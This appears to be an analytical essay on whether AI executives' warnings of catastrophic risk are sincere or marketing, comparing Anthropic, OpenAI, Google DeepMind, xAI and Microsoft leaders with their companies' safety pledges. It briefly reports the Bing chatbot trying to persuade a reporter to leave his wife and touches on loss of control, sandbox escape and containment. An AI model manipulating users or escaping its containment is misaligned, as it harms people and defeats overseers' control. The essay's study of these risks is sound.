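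His own, more modest argument is that training produces strange behaviour nobody intended. Some of it will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive. As models grow more capable, one strong enough to threaten everyone may become persistently and coherently destructive. For instance, it might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate the other players. He calls this a real risk "with a measurable probability of happening" but denies that theory alone shows it is inevitable or even probable.

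He worries more about biological weapons than about any other misuse of AI. He argues that most people who would want to release a plague currently lack the ability, which is mostly limited to highly trained scientists with a lot to lose. A chatbot that can walk anyone through the work step by step would give that ability to people who already have the motive.

Journalists differed over how seriously to take Amodei's essay. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz described it as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital." That is accurate, but it would be equally true of a sincere founder, because anyone who builds these models needs capital.

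Amodei himself gives the critics better evidence. He writes that people had told him Anthropic should stop speaking up for AI regulation and limits on chip exports because the government might retaliate, but that in the year it had been speaking up, its valuation rose more than sixfold. He means that candour did not ruin the company, while a critic would say that it helped the company grow. Neither conclusion follows, because Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and investors could have been responding to that. But the passage makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's warnings do it great harm.

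Amodei claims in a footnote that Anthropic was cautious when fear of AI was politically popular, in 2023 and 2024, and is equally cautious now that it isn't. This is partly fair, since he was telling people not to panic in 2023 and still disowns "doomerism" in 2026. But he also says he is speaking "more explicitly and with greater urgency" than before, and within months he went further. After Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here". He thought biological dangers might soon follow and serious loss-of-control risks might not be far behind. He also asked for binding rules, where earlier he had asked mainly for transparency. He says he changed his position because the evidence had improved, a reason that is at least public and can be checked.

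Amodei and Anthropic therefore both count as "warn" from 2023 onwards. Some of Anthropic's scientists are blunter. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios noted that many people saw this as either a public-relations disaster or calculated fear marketing just before the share sale. The marketing explanation assumes that investors will pay more for a company's shares after hearing that it can't control what it is building.

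### A sharper warning and a weaker promise

A month after "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

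This looks bad beside the essay, in which Amodei had written that a credible risk of danger was enough for Anthropic "to pay quite significant costs". Critics who think the warnings are empty can point out that they grew louder while Anthropic weakened its promise.

He had already given an explanation that doesn't require insincerity. He argues in the essay that stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", because if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Someone who believes this will see a pause by one company as a sacrifice that makes nobody safer. But any developer could use the same reasoning to justify continuing however dangerous the work becomes, without ever saying what evidence would make it stop alone. The new policy is good evidence that Anthropic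 won't accept a very large commercial loss on its own. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, because people often believe in a danger and still refuse to be the only ones who make sacrifices to reduce it.

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The experts called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic came first in the index with a C+ overall, and OpenAI got a C. The two companies are therefore willing to make similar promises, and they differ more clearly in what their leaders say.

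### Altman's early alarm

Altman warned earlier than Amodei and in stronger terms. He was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published his warning in February 2015. He thought that an engineered virus was more likely to cause a disaster, but that only a superhuman machine could wipe out everybody. He argued that the machine could do this out of indifference, without hating people. A few months later, according to Obsolete, he joked in public that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was helping to set up OpenAI at the time.

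Many of the founders' emails, including Altman's from 2015, became public in the dispute that followed Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement".

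These emails match what Altman was saying in public, which counts against the idea that the founders invented the fear for an audience. But Altman might well have stressed the danger to Musk whatever he privately thought, because he wanted Musk's support, and Musk was rich and already known for his fear of AI.

Two later emails are more useful because their writers were less obviously trying to please anybody. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the other founders that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. So at least one founder thought coolly about how a principled public position could serve a practical need. The email is about openness and doesn't show that anyone treated warnings the same way, but it makes that suspicion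 reasonable.

In September 2017, during an argument over who should run a for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks) and said that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They had little to gain by inventing such a worry, since they were risking a quarrel with their main funder. They feared one person controlling AI rather than AI escaping everyone's control, but they plainly took its power seriously when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Their question to Altman also shows that people who worked with him every day were unsure what he believed, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his beliefs from his essays.

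### From "existential risk" to lamplighters

Altman's warnings were most frequent in 2023, just after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. That year he said, "We face existential risk" (quoted by Olson in The Straits Times), and told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong". In May he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In July, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence, which it said could lead to human extinction.

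By November Altman's tone had softened. OpenAI broke up the superintelligence team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. That September Altman published "The Intelligence Age". The only drawback he specified was disruption to the labour market, and he was cheerful even about that. He wrote that a lamplighter who could see the modern world "would think the prosperity all around him was unimaginable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasted this line with Amodei's warnings about jobs.

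In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had already begun and was much less strange than people had expected. Someone who had read only his 2015 post might have expected a warning to follow. He did say that researchers needed to solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he presented this as one task among others and said little about what would happen if it went badly.

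Altman never came to dismiss the risk. Six weeks after "The Gentle Singularity", he discussed his fears on a podcast with the comedian Theo Von and said that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). Altman therefore counts as "warn" from 2015 until the autumn of 2023 and as "mixed" from then until August 2026, after which he supported Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI as a company is also "mixed" for the same period.

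As at Anthropic, some of the people around OpenAI's chief executive speak more plainly than he does. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and also co-wrote the 2016 safety paper, joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". OpenAI would not have chosen him if it wanted to keep the subject quiet.

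### Two models withheld as dangerous

Critics who call the warnings marketing usually cite two products. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

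In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release because it could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software. The company gave access to a few companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their software first. Olson pointed to the slick video that came with the announcement and saw a repeat of the GPT-2 story. But she also called the evidence "unsettling" and admitted that it was hard for an outsider to judge how much Anthropic was exaggerating.

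Altman was less careful when he spoke to the podcaster Ashlee Vance. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the Mythos announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards giving more people access. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that he used the phrase "fear-based marketing" in response to both Mythos and Amodei's talk of an employment crisis.

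Altman's charge that fear is incredible marketing is awkward, because he had used the words "existential risk" himself three years earlier. He may be right that fear sells AI, since he has been selling it for longer than almost anyone. But a competitor might also say this about a product that he can't yet match or doesn't want customers to wait for. And if Altman really believed the charge, he would need some reason for having used so little fear in his own marketing since 2023.

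The two decisions have less in common than critics suggest. OpenAI guessed in 2019 about what people might do with a text generator, and guessed wrong, whereas Anthropic reported in 2026 on flaws that its model had already found. Withholding GPT-2 also cost OpenAI very little, since it had no product to sell. Anthropic held back a model that many customers would have paid for, but its net loss may have been small, since it could still charge the few customers it selected and benefit from the publicity.

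The same people were involved in both decisions. Amodei helped to create GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who publicly defended its staged release as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. The group seems to have kept the practice of announcing a model and withholding it after leaving OpenAI. That fits the prior-beliefs explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that they learned in 2019 how much publicity the practice brings.

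Neither decision was a warning of catastrophic risk, though Amodei treats the flaws that Mythos found as a sign of worse to come.

### Why Altman's warnings faded

Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete that talk of extinction became a liability once there was a large business to protect. As a company grows, investors, lawyers and regulators all give its founder new reasons to sound calmer, and Lovely thinks fear of regulation was the strongest.

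A critic can accept all of Lovely's dates and still believe the warnings were hype. In 2015 OpenAI had no product and needed to attract donors, as well as researchers whom Google could pay far more. Saving the world from dangerous AI was an attractive reason to join. By 2024 OpenAI had ChatGPT and plenty of investors, so it could stop warning about the danger. Lovely partly concedes this when he writes that if AI companies ever needed doomsday fears to lure investors and engineers, "they definitely don't anymore."

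This second reading explains Altman's warnings well in 2015 but poorly in 2023. He warned most often in 2023, when ChatGPT was already one of the best-known products in the world and Microsoft had reportedly agreed that January to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. By then, the company should no longer have needed a struggling start-up's pitch. Altman may have shifted his attention from donors to lawmakers, who were just starting to think about AI rules, but that explanation replaces the sales version of the hype hypothesis with the capture version.

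OpenAI needed far more money in 2024 and 2025 than in 2015, because the models and data centres had become so expensive. If warnings of extinction attracted capital, Altman had good reason to bring them back in those years, but he wrote about prosperity instead.

Anthropic's history fits neither reading. If a growing business silences its founders, Amodei should have gone quiet as Anthropic's revenue rose from $100 million to tens of billions. He did turn hopeful in late 2024, when Lovely was writing, and Anthropic must have seemed to be following OpenAI's path, but he then became more alarmed than ever. If companies drop their warnings once they no longer need them, Anthropic should have dropped its own at the same stage, and it didn't. Since neither reading explains both companies, at most one reading is right about Altman in particular.

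Their customers may explain part of the difference. OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on the public's goodwill, and frightening people makes it harder to sell them subscriptions. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey cited by Axios. Paul Argenti, a corporate-reputation specialist, told Axios that Google and Microsoft handle their messaging more skilfully than the AI-only companies do. A bank or software company that buys from Anthropic might even be reassured by warnings about AI's risks. But ChatGPT was already a consumer product in 2023, when Altman's warnings were most alarming, so if concern about customers led him to soften them, it did so only later.

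Altman may also have softened his warnings because Anthropic was already known as the worried company. *The New York Times* called Anthropic the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism" in the summer of 2023, and Altman's softer statements began a few months later. His "fear-based marketing" remark fits this explanation, since he used it to present OpenAI as the company that trusts ordinary people with powerful tools. The timing suggests a connection, but much else happened at OpenAI that autumn, including Altman's brief removal as chief executive.

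A simpler possibility is that he changed his mind. In 2015 he had pictured an indifferent superhuman machine, and it might have encouraged him that ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. Lovely allows for this, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to conclude from a cooperative chatbot that anyone could control a superintelligence.

Anthropic's staff also affect what it says about the danger. Its founders were, by their own account, the people at OpenAI who cared most about getting safety right, and others have followed them since. Coxon, for example, had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. A chief executive with colleagues like Hubinger would have a hard time calling the danger exaggerated, even if he wanted to, and he would lose researchers whom his rivals are eager to hire. Conviction and commercial interest are hard to separate here, because Anthropic's warnings help it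 recruit people only if those people believe them.

All three explanations set out earlier predict that both companies would warn. Anthropic does, but OpenAI only partly fits the prediction. The prior-beliefs explanation fits worst, because Altman was the first of the two leaders to voice fear publicly, and his was the more extreme, yet by 2024 he was the calmer one. A leader's beliefs from ten years ago may explain why he started an AI company, but in Altman's case they are a poor guide to what he said once the company had become large.

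## Google DeepMind and xAI, where leaders warn and the company does not

Anthropic and OpenAI are separate companies, so the difference between them could come from their customers, staff or history. At Google and xAI, the difference is within each company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about losing control of AI, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, talks about the cost of adopting it too slowly. Elon Musk says AI could kill everyone, but his company xAI says nothing about that risk. If an employer's commercial interest determined what people say about catastrophe, people with the same employer should say similar things.

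### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg worried about AI before Google had any stake in his work. He met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman a year later. Google bought it in 2014. Legg listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests in *Interview with Shane Legg*, by Jonathan Despres. The interview is undated but seems to come from Legg's years as an academic researcher.

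He was much more explicit in a 2011 interview, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of this within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He also feared that once others started to worry, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

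DeepMind was a year old by then, so Legg already had a small commercial stake in AI. But talk of extinction was more likely to make him look strange than to impress anyone. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. These talks may have helped DeepMind find recruits who thought the work momentous. But they are poor evidence for the sales version of the hype hypothesis, since Legg wasn't talking to customers or investors.

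Legg is also fairly hopeful. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its makers intend. That is less comforting given that, for more than two decades, he has also forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

Hassabis's early views are harder to establish. The warnings usually quoted from him date from 2023 or later, by which time Google had owned DeepMind for nine years. He chose to start a company with Legg, so he must have known the argument that AI could cause human extinction well, but this does not show that he accepted it. The prior-beliefs explanation therefore has good support in Legg's case but only indirect support in Hassabis's.

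In October 2023 Hassabis said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can be used for good but can also be "terribly destructive", and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that nobody yet knows how controllable superintelligence will be. The Future of Life Institute collected these remarks. Legg counts as "warn" from 2011 and Hassabis from 2023. Hassabis was also among those who backed Amodei's call in September 2026.

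### Pichai and the risk of missing out

Pichai made his best-known remark about AI risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025: "The biggest risk could be missing out" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). A week earlier, Google had announced about $75 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI, according to *Google CEO says biggest risk in AI is 'missing out'* (2025). Having just committed that much money, Pichai had a strong commercial reason to want governments and businesses to move quickly on AI.

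But Pichai had said nearly the same thing at Davos in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *This is the biggest risk we face with AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk "may be failing to work on it". Google was already investing heavily in AI, so this wasn't a disinterested opinion either. But he didn't invent the line to justify the spending of 2025, and his optimism, like Legg's worry, has been steady for years.

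At Davos he also said that AI was "no different from climate", because no single company or country could make it safe and the world needed a common framework. Three years later, Hassabis used the same comparison to say that governments were moving too slowly. Both men wanted international rules, but only Hassabis said they were urgent because of the danger.

Pichai acknowledges that AI can do harm. After the March 2023 letter called for a pause, he said that AI could spread disinformation at scale (Fortune, 2023). In Paris he mentioned inaccurate answers, deepfakes and effects on society (Business Today, *Sundar Pichai*, 2025). A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, he said that the best outcomes were "neither guaranteed nor automatic" (The Statesman, *'Best outcomes of AI are not guaranteed'*, 2026). The dangers he had in mind included a digital divide and upheaval at work. The risks Pichai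 chooses to raise are ones that a large company can offer to help with.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, may have been even less worried. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that at a meeting in 2015 Page predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the court that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He is not a neutral witness, because he was suing OpenAI and wanted the jury to see its founding as a rescue mission. If his account is right, Page took the idea of superhuman AI seriously and wasn't afraid of it. An executive can believe that AI will be immensely powerful, and want investors to believe it, without mentioning extinction.

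### Do they only have different audiences?

A supporter of the hype hypothesis could reply that Hassabis and Pichai speak to different audiences. Pichai speaks to shareholders, advertisers and governments, who want to hear that Google's spending will pay off. Hassabis has to recruit scientists, many of whom want a boss who takes the danger seriously. On this view, each man says what suits his listeners, and both messages help Google.

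Hassabis and Pichai both appeared on Fridman's podcast in 2025, so we can compare what they told the same audience. Hassabis doubted that people would find superintelligence easy to control. Pichai praised recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, for how much it could speed up creative work. Meta's Alexandr Wang fears that this process could end human control. But when Fridman asked Pichai directly about the chance that AI destroys humanity, Pichai said that the underlying risk was fairly high, though he was optimistic because people would unite against the danger as it grew. His direct answer was much closer to Hassabis's view, which suggests that the two differ more in what they volunteer than in what they believe.

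Pichai counts as "mixed" because he mentions catastrophe only in passing. Google as a company counts as "silent". In a typical company message, a post about Europe, Google says that more than 100 new EU digital regulations since 2019 have held businesses back and that too few businesses use AI.

Hassabis gives his warnings to newspapers and television programmes as well as to scientists. In 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that he would support a pause in the most advanced work if other developers also stopped. Pichai had urged the same audience of executives and politicians to hurry in 2020. The difference in audiences therefore explains Pichai's reticence fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Hassabis is so candid in front of the people who decide what Google may sell.

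If warnings of catastrophe helped sell AI, Pichai could repeat the ones Hassabis already gives. If they did Google serious harm, he would have a strong reason to make Hassabis stop. Google has apparently let Hassabis give these warnings for years while the company itself does not, which suggests that its managers don't think they affect the business much either way. The managers may also think Hassabis is too valuable to antagonise. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior scientist who left Google in 2023, felt he couldn't speak freely while he worked there, so some pressure probably exists, even if it hasn't silenced Hassabis.

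The business-model explanation fits Pichai but not Hassabis. Treating DeepMind as a start-up inside Google doesn't solve this problem, because DeepMind doesn't have to persuade outside investors to pay for its next model.

### Musk's warnings since 2014

Musk has been warning about AI for longer than Altman or Amodei, and his commercial position has changed far more than his message. Most of the statements below come from the Future of Life Institute's collection.

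| Date | Musk's statement | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" and needs regulatory oversight | Had not yet helped to found OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Signed the letter calling for a pause | Was setting up xAI |
| September 2023 | Told senators there was "some chance" above zero that AI "will kill us all" | Ran xAI |
| October 2024 | Put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20% | Ran xAI, which was seeking investors |
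| November 2025 | Said that in the long term AI would be in charge and humans would not | Ran xAI, which by then owned the social network X |
| April 2026 | Told a jury that AI "could kill us all" | Was suing OpenAI; SpaceX, his rocket company, owned xAI |

The prior-beliefs explanation fits this record better than it fits Altman's. Musk warned about AI before he had an AI company, and he did not soften his warnings as the company grew. He also acted on his early fears by giving at least $38 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. He testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he claimed to have had "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time.

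Two entries in the table look more commercial. Musk gave his 10 to 20% estimate at a summit in Saudi Arabia while xAI was looking for money, as the sales version of the hype hypothesis would predict. He also signed the 2023 pause letter at about the time he incorporated xAI, and a pause in training the largest models would have given a new company time to catch up. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him in court why he hadn't disclosed his plans, and Musk replied that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His reply played down the letter's warning that civilisation might lose control of its future. But he had been saying much the same thing for nine years when he signed it, so the chance to hold back his rivals can't be the origin of the belief.

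### How xAI behaves

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a for-profit company. In March 2025 it bought X, formerly Twitter, for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 through a share swap that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, as The Decoder reported. xAI needed the rescue because it owed billions of dollars and brought in little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Within three years xAI went from a start-up that depended on outside investors to a subsidiary of SpaceX, a large company with other products. Throughout that time Musk kept warning of catastrophe, but xAI issued no warnings of its own.

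Musk arguably speaks for xAI, so a separate company warning might be redundant, but that doesn't explain xAI's conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They said that xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities had "gaping holes" and that it had no procedure linking its own danger thresholds to release decisions, so nothing in its rules required it to hold back a model that crossed one. xAI has published a risk management framework that promises "public transparency", but the institute could not find out whether the company plans to report misuse of its models. xAI also did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

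The institute sympathizes with leaders who warn of catastrophe, which makes this grade more persuasive. One of its seven reviewers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had been Musk's expert witness that spring, at $5,000 an hour. Russell's grades are confidential, but it is hard to accuse a panel that included him of hostility to Musk.

xAI's practice on model weights is to publish old models and keep the newest closed. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. When Savitt asked whether xAI had published its advanced versions of Grok, Musk answered "No, but it will". He also said that there were plans to release Grok 4.1 and 4.2, according to Financial Express' *'We could all die as a result of AI'*. Back in 2016, when Ilya Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as its AI advanced, Musk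 had replied "Yup".

Musk keeps warning of catastrophe even though xAI publishes some of its model weights, which is some evidence against the open-weights explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because competitors have already overtaken the models xAI gives away. Musk's promises to release weights are also hard to reconcile with his fears, because he could never take the models back.

The trial exposed a more basic inconsistency. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* pointed out that Musk testified OpenAI began as a non-profit because he was concerned about safety, yet he founded xAI to make a profit five years after leaving OpenAI's board. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk said OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought profit, which would mean xAI can't be safe either. xAI also publishes model cards, but when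 Savitt asked about OpenAI's version, informally called a "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the OpenAI trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

### When a founder's fear doesn't shape his company

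Before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that, despite the risks he described, their client "is creating a company that is in the exact same space". She suspected that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands (AP, *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial*, 2026).

Musk could argue, much as Amodei does for Anthropic, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who fear it should help build it. But this argument only works if they build it more carefully than their rivals do. The index, which ranks Anthropic first and xAI seventh, gives some support to Amodei's use of the argument but none to Musk's.

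Musk probably believes that AI is dangerous, and that it is most dangerous in other people's hands. His conduct is some evidence that he doesn't believe his own warnings, but his warnings in 2014 are strong evidence that he does, because he had so little to gain from them. He also publicly supported California's proposed AI safety law in 2024, although it would have covered xAI too. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest in other people's hands can be alarmed about OpenAI and Google but worry very little about his own laboratory, so the fear gives him a reason to compete and hardly any reason to slow down.

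Such a belief is easy to use against a rival. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's board and award more than $150 billion in damages, and a win could have derailed OpenAI's share listing. His talk of extinction made OpenAI's alleged betrayal sound much graver than a dispute about a charity's legal form, and he returned to it so often that the judge told him the jury had got the point. OpenAI argued that he was suing to help xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the suit in May 2026. Musk said he would appeal.

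Musk was telling a jury that a competitor couldn't be trusted with something deadly. None of the three versions of the hype hypothesis quite describes this use of a warning, because he wasn't telling customers that Grok was powerful, asking for rules or drawing attention away from present harms. A warning can serve his purpose whether or not the speaker believes it, but it works only if the listeners don't ask whether the speaker's own company can be trusted.

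Text messages shown at the trial are strong evidence of the rivalry. In February 2025, shortly before he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg whether he would join him and others in bidding for its intellectual property, according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026). Zuckerberg had tried in 2014 to talk Musk out of his public warnings. Someone mainly concerned with keeping advanced AI away from people who took the danger lightly would have had good reason to ask somebody else, though Musk may simply have wanted a rich partner.

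## Microsoft's mixed record

When Garrison Lovely surveyed technology executives in 2024, he listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who dismiss the possibility of extinction. He cited a June 2023 WIRED interview, quoted in Obsolete, in which Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" and spoke of abundance for all eight billion people on Earth. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had just signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Nadella himself had called runaway AI "a real problem" that February. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, talks about losing control of AI in terms similar to Anthropic's.

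### Nadella's conditional worry

Nadella made the February remark while launching a new version of the Bing search engine built with OpenAI's technology. According to a transcript that a reader posted at Obsolete, the interviewer reminded him that people such as Stephen Hawking, Musk and Altman had feared AI might mean "lights out for humanity". Nadella said that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, and that the way to deal with it was "to make sure it never runs away", CBS News' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google with the help of AI* reports. He wanted companies to start with uses in which humans are clearly in charge, and consider other uses once the models were safer and easier to explain.

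Nadella sounded calmer in May, after the open letter calling for a pause. He said that AI was "moving fast in the right direction" and that Microsoft had chosen to keep humans in the loop, according to NBC Philadelphia. Walia (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella raises alarm on AI* that by October he was again talking about the danger of losing control, this time with the publisher Mathias Döpfner. So the WIRED interview doesn't mark a lasting change of mind. In it, Nadella said he would welcome AGI, which plays down the danger without denying it.

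He gave a much fuller answer in early 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read him a line from his own 2017 book about "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limits. Nadella replied that societies assume humans own property and are liable for harm, so nobody can deploy an AI system unless some person is responsible for it, and no society will let that person blame the AI. He granted that an AI takeoff, in which systems rapidly become far more capable than people, "may be a real problem", but he thought legal problems would come first.

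Patel said a takeoff needs only one country with more amenable laws. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states and criminals. Patel brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to get a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife, and asked what would happen when swarms of much more capable agents misbehaved for months. Nadella said Microsoft set aside computing power for alignment research and would need to monitor such agents and keep them in a sandbox, a closed environment that a program can't leave. Patel objected that models with web search had already left the sandbox.

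Liability gives a company good reason to be careful with a product it controls, but it does much less about a system nobody controls, which was what Patel was asking about. In both 2023 and 2025, Nadella admitted that the danger might be real and then turned to something a software company knows how to manage. In 2025 he also dismissed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Windows Central, but that is a complaint about companies boasting of progress and has little to do with whether the technology is dangerous.

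Nadella counts as "mixed" from February 2023 onwards. After Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, he gave a long interview about competition, pricing and data centres, published as Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, in which catastrophe never came up. In September 2026 he welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to Anews' *Microsoft chief backs pacing AI, independent evaluators for superintelligence* (2026). This was more sympathetic to people worried about AI than most of his earlier statements.

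Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has taken a similar position. He told reporters in November 2023 that AGI would not arrive within a year and might take decades, but that companies should work on safety now. He called for "safety brakes" to keep AI under human control wherever it runs critical infrastructure. He is also "mixed" because he called for precautions but said little about the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

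Scott counts as "warn" only because he signed one statement. Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, signed it too, but his signature doesn't count towards the company's record because he has held no formal role there since 2020.

### Suleyman before and after he joined Microsoft

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later started a chatbot company, Inflection AI. In 2023, while running Inflection, he published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar. He argued in it that AI and synthetic biology would become so cheap and widespread that containing them would be extremely hard, and that governments might end up choosing between catastrophe and oppressive surveillance. But he also told MIT Technology Review that year that the debate about existential risk was a distraction from practical problems such as privacy and bias.

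Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products, and several of Inflection's researchers came with him. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time barred it from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train. In November 2025, once Microsoft was free of those limits, Suleyman announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence.

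Suleyman (2025) gave his plainest warning up to then in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that came with the announcement. He distinguishes containing an AI system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about humans not to harm them). A superintelligence that kept improving itself would need both forever. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and some people would be trying to do harm. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee safety.

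He proposes building AI for particular fields and limiting how far it can act alone. In medicine, for example, he writes that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the published case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors manage about 20% at most. A system that only diagnoses illness should be easier to contain than one that can do everything.

This is a reasonable idea, but Suleyman promises more than his argument supports. He says nobody knows how to guarantee safety, yet he describes Microsoft's version as a controllable AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". He also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported, which doesn't sound much like AI for one narrow field. A sceptic would notice that Suleyman is both warning of the danger and offering the safe product. Altman made a similar complaint about Anthropic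 and its bomb shelter.

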